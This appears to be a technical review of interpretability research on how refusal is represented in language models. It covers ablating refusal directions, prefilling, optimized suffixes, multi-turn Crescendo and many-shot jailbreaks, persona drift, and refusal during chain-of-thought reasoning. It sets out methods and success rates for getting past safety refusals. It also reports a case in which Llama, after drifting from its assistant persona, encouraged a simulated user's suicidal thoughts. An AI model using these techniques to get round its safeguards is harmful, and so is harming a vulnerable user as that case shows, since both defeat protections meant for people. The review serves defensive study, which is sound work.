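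Across four attacks, HARC lowered the average attack score from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B. The models' general abilities barely changed. Chua and colleagues call the score an attack success rate, but it is the average of a judge's 1-to-5 ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.1 could mean that one reply in ten fully complied, or that four in ten received a 2, which the judge gives to replies that offer only a warning or general information.

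Chua and colleagues also trained versions without some parts of the loss. The table gives each version's average score over three attacks (PAIR, persuasion and code), then the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 / 10.9% | 0.631 / 9.1% |
| Refusals and preserved behaviour only | 0.233 / 6.5% | 0.400 / 9.6% |
| With the prompt loss added | 0.120 / 3.9% | 0.147 / 5.7% |
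| With the reply loss added | 0.113 / 7.8% | 0.217 / 10.4% |
| With both added | 0.120 / 3.5% | 0.173 / 2.6% |

Training on the directions clearly helped beyond ordinary refusal training. Using both the prompt and the reply gave the fewest false refusals, but did not make the models more resistant than using one alone. This weakly supports the idea that a defence needs the reply signal to catch attacks that hide harm in the prompt.

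Code attacks remained the hardest to stop. Their score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. After training, persona and PAIR prompts had moved towards ordinary harmful prompts in activation space, but code prompts still resembled harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss can only amplify an existing signal, and activations at right angles to both directions contain almost none.

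The mathematics does not support this explanation. If an activation has length *L* and makes an angle *θ* with a direction, moving the activation can raise the cosine of that angle at a rate of at most sin *θ* / *L*. This rate is highest at right angles, so the loss's gradient would be largest there. A simpler explanation is that the training data did not contain the code attacks, and what the model learned from plain harmful requests did not generalize to them.

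HARC also worked in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-70B, the score for PAIR fell from 0.785 to 0.008 and the score for code attacks from 0.688 to 0.242. But an attacker who can change the weights can undo the protection with little training. Fine-tuning the defended Llama-3.1-8B on about 160 harmful examples returned it to roughly its original behaviour.

### Why one projection cannot classify every attack

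Attacks that produce harmful answers can move the model's activations in different ways. The invented scores below follow the three patterns in Llama. In this example, a detector flags any score above 3.

| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 5 | Both |
| Persona | 5 | 1 | Harmfulness only |
| Rewritten request | −1 | 5 | Refusal only |
| Request hidden in code | 0 | 0 | Neither |
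| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A detector that uses only the refusal score misses the persona prompt, and one that uses only the harmfulness score misses the rewritten request. Flagging a prompt when either score is high catches both, but a request written in code still scores like a harmless one. Detecting it would require a different direction or a measurement taken during the reply.

The same differences affect tests that restore a lost component during an attack. If a PAIR prompt did not lower the refusal component at the measured layer, there is no lost refusal to restore there, so researchers would need to restore the harmfulness component instead.

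Knowing the type of attack is not enough to tell which signal to restore. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal in Llama-3.1-8B, but He and colleagues found that probes on the later layers of Llama-2 7B still classified PAIR prompts as harmful. PAIR is a method of searching for jailbreaks that writes new prompts for each request and model, so the prompts it finds may work in different ways.

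## Counting the directions that control refusal

Refusal may depend on more than one direction, even once it is separated from harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues switched off most refusals with a single direction per model, but later studies found more directions that control refusal. These studies disagree about what the number of directions means.

### What "one direction" can mean

The claim that refusal depends on one direction can mean three things. The first is that one vector is enough to control refusal, so that removing it stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. The second is that the vector is necessary, so the model never refuses without it. The third is that the model has a single refusal behaviour, which many different vectors can adjust.

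Suppose activations had two entries and a model refused whenever their sum was above 4. Refusal would depend on only one number, the sum, but removing either of two perpendicular directions could stop a refusal. For example, a request at (3, 3) has a sum of 6, and setting either entry to zero lowers the sum to 3. Neither direction is necessary for refusal in general, because the model also refuses requests at (0, 5) and (5, 0).

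Arditi and colleagues' interventions show that one vector is often enough, but they cannot distinguish one dial from several mechanisms.

### Finding directions by their effects

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of subtracting average activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent. The loss had three parts, matching the tests Arditi and colleagues had used to choose among their candidate directions.

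The tests covered seven Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, ablating the new direction gave an attack success rate within about 2 points of the rate from ablating the difference in means. It also reduced TruthfulQA accuracy by about 40% less on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 51.4 with the new direction and to 47.8 with the difference in means. The difference in means therefore seems to include something that affects truthfulness but is not needed to control refusal.

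The search depended partly on the earlier method. It needed harmful answers and refusals as targets, and Wollschläger and colleagues produced these by ablating or adding the difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every search may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A concept cone consists of every vector of the form

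λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ,

where the basis vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, no λ is negative, and at least one is positive. In two dimensions this is a quarter of the plane. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal, which is a stronger condition than requiring it of the basis vectors alone.

In the example above, the two axes form such a cone for the request at (3, 3). Ablating (0.6, 0.8), which lies inside the cone, leaves (0.48, −0.36) and reduces the sum from 6 to 0.12. Ablating (0.6, −0.8), which lies outside it, leaves (3.36, 2.52) and reduces the sum only to 5.88, because the direction's two components have opposite signs and their effects on the sum nearly cancel.

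To find a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues trained all its basis vectors together, applying the loss to them and to random directions between them. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal, but the least effective directions became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

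Different directions from Gemma's four-dimensional cone also worked on different prompts. Trying a few of them on each prompt and keeping the best result gave more successes than sampling the same number of replies with one direction ablated. With many attempts, the randomness in sampling mattered more than the choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues interpret the advantage with few attempts as a sign that the directions capture complementary parts of refusal.

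As with perpendicular attack directions in image classifiers, the directions in a cone may all affect a single refusal score. This explanation is less likely for larger cones, however. If the score were a sum of five equal parts, ablating one basis vector would remove only a fifth of it, so the model would stop refusing only requests close to the threshold. The weaker results in higher dimensions fit the single-score explanation, but they would also fit a model with only a few separate refusal mechanisms.

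### Perpendicular directions that interact

Removing an activation's component along one direction leaves its component along a perpendicular direction unchanged in that layer, but can change it in later layers. Suppose the next layer adds the first entry of an activation to the second, so that (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). If a researcher sets the first entry to zero beforehand, the layer's input is (0, 1) and so is its output. The second entry is then 1 instead of 3, although the researcher changed only the first.

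In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each one separately on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer considered. To find such directions, they added a penalty to the training loss for any change in these cosine similarities over the first 90% of layers.

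Two perpendicular directions cannot strictly meet this condition if the activation has a component along both, because ablating one shortens the activation and so raises its cosine with the other. The effect is small in practice, so the condition is best read as approximate. For example, if the ablated direction had a cosine of 0.2 with the activation, the other cosine would rise by only about 2%.

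Wollschläger and colleagues trained several directions in sequence, each independent of the difference in means and of all earlier directions. Each one stopped refusals more often than random vectors did, although success declined as the sequence went on. Results varied between runs, so the researchers trained five candidates at each step and kept the one that best suppressed refusal.

They then ablated several of these directions at once in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each added direction. With four, it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction, and further directions added little. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not help, so ablating more vectors does not by itself raise the success rate. But those vectors may have pointed in similar directions, which would make them a weak control.

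An attacker can also suppress at least one of the independent directions through text. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes to make the model agree and to suppress that direction. The suffixes lowered the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation, and they succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. Because the optimization rewarded this suppression, the result does not show that ordinary suffixes work the same way.

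### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals for different reasons share a direction. They defined 11 categories of refusal from four published test sets. Most concern safety or content policy, while four cover requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human, for example by assuming it has a body.

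Each category's direction is the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. The paper describes the typical cosine between two categories' directions in Gemma 2 9B as 0.4 to 0.6, but the cosines ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and 26 of the 55 pairs were above 0.6. The safety categories were generally closer to one another than to the four other categories. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions recomputed from new prompts in the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

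However, part of the similarity may come from the benign prompts, because ten of the 11 categories used the same benign pool. If *a* and *b* are the averages for two categories and *c* is the average for the benign prompts, the two directions are *a* − *c* and *b* − *c*. When *a*, *b* and *c* have equal lengths and are perpendicular, these directions have a cosine of 0.5, even though the two categories have nothing in common. A moderate cosine is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal component.

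Joad and colleagues next steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B along each direction, using 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 benign ones. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, depending on the direction. This comparison cannot reveal much about how the directions differ, because refusal rates will be similar for any direction that makes the model refuse nearly everything.

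The weaker settings are more informative. At a strength of 30, refusals of benign prompts in Gemma ranged from 38% to 82%, so some directions had a larger effect than others at the same strength. But the trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals was similar across directions. Steering at 30 along the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of prompts it should decline and 66% of benign ones. Steering at 60 along the direction for humanizing requests gave 100% and 66%. In Qwen, by contrast, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, with rates of 50% and 47%.

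The directions also changed the reasons given for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for unsupported requests, all 25 refusals they classified cited the model's limitations, even though the prompts were harmful. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it had no body. Steering along the direction for unqualified advice made all the refusals cite safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where for many directions the most common explanation appeared in only about half of the refusals.

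### Removing one category's direction

Ablation gives less support to the idea of a single dial. Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety prompts and tested each category on 47 prompts that Gemma had originally refused. Refusals of benign prompts nearly disappeared in all three models, as did most safety refusals in Gemma and Qwen. But in the four categories unrelated to safety, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of prompts, Llama 11% to 49%, and Qwen 15% to 47%. The difference between safety and other refusals was less clear in Llama, where 43% of refusals remained in one safety category.

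They also compared directions built from different sets of prompts on a test pool covering all 11 categories. The table shows the percentage of harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts that the models stopped refusing. The curated set came from one safety dataset. The short-question set drew on many categories but kept only brief questions that the model had refused plainly. The last two rows are averages over five random samples.

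| Prompts used to build the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range over 11) | 0.9–91.8% | 14.1–39.8% | 0–14.1% |
| Curated safety prompts | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Short questions with plain refusals | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Equal mixture of all 11 categories | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that a direction built from all 11 categories suppresses refusal broadly, and they take this as a sign of a shared component. However, the success rates they quote for it, 69.5% to 87.1%, match those of the curated and short-question sets in their appendix. The direction built from all 11 categories did much worse on average. A single vector can still remove most refusals, but its effectiveness does not seem to come from covering every category.

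The single-category results are also weak evidence for separate mechanisms. If each direction controlled refusal in its own category, removing it should at least stop refusals there. In Gemma, removing the hate-speech direction stopped only 0.6% of refusals across the seven safety categories, including hate speech. So a vector that can cause refusal may contribute little to the refusals a model normally gives.

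The choice of prompts mattered even within one source. Both the curated set and one of the 11 categories came from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled for harmfulness. In Gemma, removing the direction derived from the curated set stopped 95.7% of refusals in the safety categories, while removing the direction derived from the WildGuardMix category stopped 2.5%.

### Shared features with different weights

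Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that the categories share. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, measured at the token just before the reply. Averaging the directions of the ten highest-ranked features gave a steering vector that raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

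Directions can differ considerably and still use the same features. If one category combines two perpendicular features in a ratio of 3 to 1 and another combines them in a ratio of 1 to 3, the cosine between their directions is only 0.6. Joad and colleagues propose that all refusals share a core set of features, and that less common features determine the style or subject. When they rebuilt each category's direction from its refusal features, the average cosine with the original was between 0.85 and 0.97.

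For a broader comparison in Gemma, they kept the 1,000 highest-ranked of 16,384 features in each category. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of these appeared in all 11 lists. The lists may be too long for this overlap to be good evidence of a large shared core. If only a few hundred features were more active on refused prompts, features tied at zero would fill the remaining places, and the same tie-breaking rule could put the same inactive features in every list. Comparing only the top 10 or 50 features would be more convincing.

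Shared features also don't necessarily have one fixed meaning. A language model labelled one of them as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when given only examples of that category.

### One dial or independent mechanisms

Both interpretations can be partly right, because several independent signals could contribute to one decision. Suppose the difference in means added 4 to a refusal score, four other directions added 1 each, and the model refused when the total was above 4. Removing the difference in means would lower the total from 8 to 4 and stop the refusal, as would removing all four other directions. Removing only one of the four would leave 7, and the model would still refuse.

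This resembles what Wollschläger and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, where independent directions were each weaker than the difference in means but stronger together. Two simpler explanations fit less well. If any one of several mechanisms could cause refusal alone, removing the difference in means should have had little effect. If refusal needed all of them at once, removing more directions after the first should have added nothing.

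Gradual improvement could also occur because different directions control refusals on different topics. If one direction controlled refusals about fraud and another controlled refusals about violence, removing both would stop more refusals than removing either one, even if no prompt depended on both. Recording which prompts each direction affects would help distinguish these explanations.

The one-dial reading fits the effects of adding directions better than the effects of removing them. Adding any vector that raises the final score can cause refusal, even if the model rarely uses that vector. Removing a vector has an effect only if the activation has a component along it, so the refusals left after ablation are better evidence of separate contributions. Joad and colleagues measured just before the reply and leave earlier positions to future work, so the shared features they found might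 belong to a common final stage.

### Removing several related directions

Requiring directions to be perpendicular may exclude useful ones. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) looked for related directions with a self-organizing map, which fits a grid of points to the shape of a dataset. They trained a grid of 16 points on activations from 4,000 harmful prompts, then subtracted the average harmless activation from each point to get 16 directions. With only one point, this method would give approximately the ordinary difference in means. Many of the 16 directions had moderate or high cosine similarities with one another.

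An automated search then selected two to seven of the directions to ablate together, using a harm judge's scores on validation prompts. The table shows attack success on 159 new harmful requests.

| Model | Difference in means | Two directions | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
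| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 5.0% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

Removing several directions worked better than removing one in all eight models. Piras and colleagues used each model's default system prompt, and Arditi and colleagues had also found that removing a single direction worked poorly in Llama-2 with its default prompt. Some of the refusal that remains in Llama-2 after a single direction is removed therefore depends on other directions in its activations.

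The size of the advantage is less certain. The search tried up to 512 combinations and chose among them by how often they produced harmful answers, while the single direction was not chosen by a comparable search. In Gemma 2 9B, one direction found with the gradient method reached 91.8%, so most of the gain there could come from choosing a better direction. The single-direction baseline also looks weak for Llama-3 8B. Wollschläger and colleagues obtained 79.7% with a difference in means on the same model, although they used different test requests and a different judge. A fairer comparison would use the same search to choose the best single direction from the grid.

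Removing seven related vectors one after another also differs from removing a seven-dimensional space. For example, removing the component of the activation (4, 3) along the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3). Then removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives (−1.44, 1.08), which again has a component along (1, 0). The number of vectors removed is therefore not a measure of how many dimensions refusal has.

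Piras and colleagues did not report how the ablations affected general abilities, and the harm judge cannot detect damage to unrelated tasks. In Llama-2, removing seven directions reduced the average spread of activations for harmful requests from 5.85 to 1.25, so the intervention probably removed information about the requests as well as refusal.

### The model, the training data or the search method

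The search method influences the count. Joad and colleagues report 11 directions because they defined 11 categories, and Piras and colleagues removed at most seven because their search went no higher. The cones of Wollschläger and colleagues have no exact maximum size, because their weakest directions lose effectiveness gradually and researchers must choose what success rate counts as control. A claim that refusal has five dimensions means little unless it specifies the success threshold, the type of intervention and the prompts used to test it.

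The count also seems to depend on the model. The same method found cones with more dimensions in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest this is because the larger models' activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model). But a model with a larger activation space does not have to use more directions for refusal, and the models also differ in other ways.

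*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) provides evidence that training data affects the geometry of refusal. Training on a refusal pushes the model's activations towards those that produce the reply's first word. These pushes are similar for all prompts if every refusal opens with "I", but if the openings vary, the pushes point in more varied directions and a single vector should capture less of the resulting change.

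Labunets measured this with stable rank. The stable rank of a set of vectors is their total squared length divided by the largest amount of it that lies along any single direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and 3 if they are spread evenly over three perpendicular directions. For the target words alone, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so four equally common openings give 4.

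Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, with each version's refusals using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. To compare the versions fairly, Labunets took each at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the prompts. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the differences between activations on refused prompts and the benign average, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer refusals.

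Since the prompts and the starting model stayed the same, this is better evidence of a training effect than a comparison between released models would be. But it comes from one small model and 40 prompts, and Labunets did not test whether removing several vectors would restore the attack's success. Stable rank measures how widely activations vary rather than how many directions control refusal.

In another experiment, Labunets compared groups of 80 harmful prompts that differed in how varied the opening words of a single unmodified model's refusals were. Groups with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation was less effective on them. A difference in measured rank between two models could therefore come from the choice of prompts.

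None of these four studies tested a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Most of their directions come from activations at the end of the prompt, and a reasoning model can still change its assessment of a request after that point.

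## Following the model's state across tokens, turns and reasoning

A model's activations can keep changing after the prompt ends, as the model writes a reply, works through a chain of thought or continues a conversation. Some researchers therefore follow a trajectory, a series of activation measurements taken in order.

### Three kinds of trajectory

A trajectory across layers shows how a signal builds up as the model processes one token. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-2's activations grouped by refusal only in later layers. A trajectory across tokens shows how the signal changes at one layer as the model reads a prompt or writes a reply. A trajectory across turns has one measurement per exchange in a conversation, usually taken at the end of the user's message or averaged over the model's reply.

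A single measurement at the last prompt token can miss an attack that works gradually. Suppose a model refuses when a request scores above 3 along the refusal direction, and a plain harmful request scores 5. An attacker asks four questions that score 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and gets the harmful material in the fourth reply. A slightly unusual harmless question could also score 2, so only the steady rise across turns distinguishes this conversation from a harmless one.

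The models in these studies keep no memory beyond their input text, so the same text always produces the same activations. A trajectory across turns therefore has no momentum of its own, unlike the path of a moving object, and a plot of it may only redescribe the conversation in numbers. The plot adds information if early measurements predict a later event, such as the turn at which refusal fails. The prediction should hold for new conversations and be more accurate than one based on the turn number or on reading the text.

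### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made base models start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making that opening more likely.

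Qi and colleagues then compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at every token of harmful answers to the same instructions. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Some of that drop may be unrelated to safety, because later tokens are often easier for any model to predict.

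A more direct test is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.8, the model will produce the harmful reply less than once in a thousand attempts. An attacker who supplies the first token raises that to 80%. Optimized suffixes may exploit the same weakness, since attackers usually search for suffixes that make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

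Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, aiming to extend the effect of safety training further into the response. Half the time, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to stop partway through such an answer. The table shows attack success before and after this fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | After |
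|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, same 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The prefilling attacks closely resemble the new training examples, so the near-complete protection against them is not surprising. The suffix attacks are a better test of the explanation. They succeeded considerably less often but still worked sometimes, which suggests that shallow training explains only part of their success.

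Later work shows that the depth of the effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Across three models, suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 averaged 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.

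The model may also still represent harm after it has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers for the start of an assistant's turn partway through a reply. Activations at those markers separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly the longer the reply had run, while activations at the reply's own words gave a much weaker signal. Together with the late harm signals that Chua and colleagues found, this suggests that shallow training leaves the model with information about harm that has little effect on what it writes next. A signal can therefore seem to fade over a reply only because researchers are measuring it at the wrong tokens.

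### Attacks spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, each message may look harmless on its own. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and uses the model's own answers to move towards a harmful goal. The study tested Llama-3 8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, a defence that fine-tunes the model so that its activations on harmful content point at right angles to the original ones. Automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the defended one. The defence's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-prompt attacks.

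To study the activations, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand. They kept the final harmful reply of each attack fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it, starting with only the last question and adding earlier exchanges one at a time. They then used a probe, trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single exchanges, to classify every token of the reply as harmful or benign. The probe was more than 99% accurate on held-out data from the same source.

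As they restored more of the conversation, the probe generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added exchange. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same material, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose sharply, although the reply was the same.

This experiment shows that context changes how the model represents a reply, but it measures only the final reply, so it can't identify the turn at which the model became willing to give it. Dividing the text into turns seems to matter little. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the entire conversation into a single user message, the probe results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked.

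The probe may also detect something other than harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. It was trained only on single exchanges, so it might classify a reply as benign because a long conversation came before it. Placing the same reply after an equally long but unrelated conversation would test this. Including failed attacks would show whether the drop is related to whether an attack succeeds.

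In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) seem to find the opposite. They ran three multi-turn attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They derived harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, then tested them on 100 other goals. The directions separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better in later turns, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

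Both results could be correct. If a long conversation lowers every harmfulness score by the same amount, harmful conversations remain separable from harmless ones but can fall below a boundary learned from single exchanges. The results may also differ because Husieva and Alvarez measured the user's messages instead of the reply. Those messages may become more explicit as an attack goes on, which would make them easier to separate from harmless ones even if the model represented harm in the same way throughout.

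The studies' findings about turns conflict. When Husieva and Alvarez merged the conversation into one message, separation generally got worse. They found that the harmfulness directions for different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity, with X-Teaming's the least similar, so one direction may not be enough to track every multi-turn attack. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether a model's position at one turn predicts a failure to refuse at a later one.

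### Examples as accumulating evidence

Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. The model often changes little at first and then switches quickly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain the switch by treating each example as evidence about how the model should behave. Steering has the same kind of effect, but they interpret it as changing the model's starting assumption. If *p* is the probability of the behaviour, their equation is

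log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *γN*^(1 − *α*) + *am*.

Here *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the steering strength. The constant *b* sets how likely the behaviour is without examples or steering. The constant *γ* weights the examples, *a* weights the steering, and *α* makes each further example count less than the one before.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero. As long as *b* + *am* is negative, this happens at

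*N* = (−(*b* + *am*) / *γ*)^(1 / (1 − *α*)).

Suppose *b* is −6, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5. Without steering, the switch comes at 6² = 36 examples. The probability is about 12% with 16 examples and about 88% with 64. If steering adds 2, the switch comes at 4² = 16 examples. A little steering can therefore replace many examples, and a model that looks safe with 16 examples may already be close to the switch.

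Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers that fit the persona. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98. The predicted and measured switching points correlated at 0.97.

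The equation for this trajectory predicts the number of examples at which behaviour should change. The test held out steering strengths rather than long prompts, so it shows that the equation can predict the switching point at a new strength once researchers have seen the switch at others. To warn of an attack, the equation would have to predict the switch from short prompts alone. It also still needs testing on harmful requests that a model would refuse, because the questions tested which statements the model agrees with. The equation fails when steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

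### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model can also change its behaviour over a conversation without anyone attacking it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions normally and in 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a ghost or a bard. The Assistant Axis is the average activation over normal replies minus the average over role-played replies. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

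Lu and colleagues then had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

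The evidence suggests that the model's position depends mainly on the latest user message, not that each turn pushes the model further from where it was, as the word "drift" implies. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position changed. Even if every message fixed the position completely, the latest one could explain at most about half of the variation in the change, because the change also depends on the previous message. It would explain less when consecutive messages are similar, as they usually are. The low figure is therefore not evidence of drift. A better test would be whether the previous position improves the prediction of the next one once the latest message is known.

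One case study also suggests that the model's position changes with what the user requests. Qwen was playing an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it started far from the assistant end. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its projection returned to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had complied with earlier ones.

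To test whether this position predicts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 first turns in which the model played different roles, then followed each one with 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the assistant end in the first turn, the more harmful its answers tended to be in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. That leaves at least 73% of the variation in harmfulness unexplained. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The role instruction also stayed in the conversation, so it could have caused both the distance from the assistant end and the harm.

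Activation capping, an intervention, gives better evidence that the position matters. If an activation's projection onto the axis is below a set minimum, capping raises it to that minimum. For example, if the minimum is 3 and the projection is 1, capping adds 2 along the axis. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. Position on the axis therefore has some effect on whether persona attacks succeed, though it may matter less for attacks that leave the assistant persona intact.

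### Refusal during a chain of thought

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal in reasoning models and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In several poorly protected models, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are fixed tokens that close the reasoning just before the answer. Better-protected models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

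Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they took the probe's examples of refusal from harmful requests in AdvBench, and its examples of normal replies from a collection of general conversations. A high score during the reasoning could therefore mean only that the model is processing harmful subject matter, rather than that it intends to refuse.

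Their intervention does connect the closing tokens to behaviour. They looked for attention heads that lowered the refusal score at those tokens and switched off a small share of them. A 3% threshold was enough to bring attack success below 10%. They also rescaled the heads' outputs to keep the text from breaking down. This matters because the judge counted only harmful answers as successful attacks, so a garbled reply would have counted as a successful defence.

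In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used the text instead of a probe to look for the point at which the outcome becomes fixed. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought, let the model write the rest ten times, and scored the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. For each of two models, they used 32 prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes.

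In a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the reasoning opened by describing the model as trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and 0 when it opened by describing someone as asking the model about it. The same two openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

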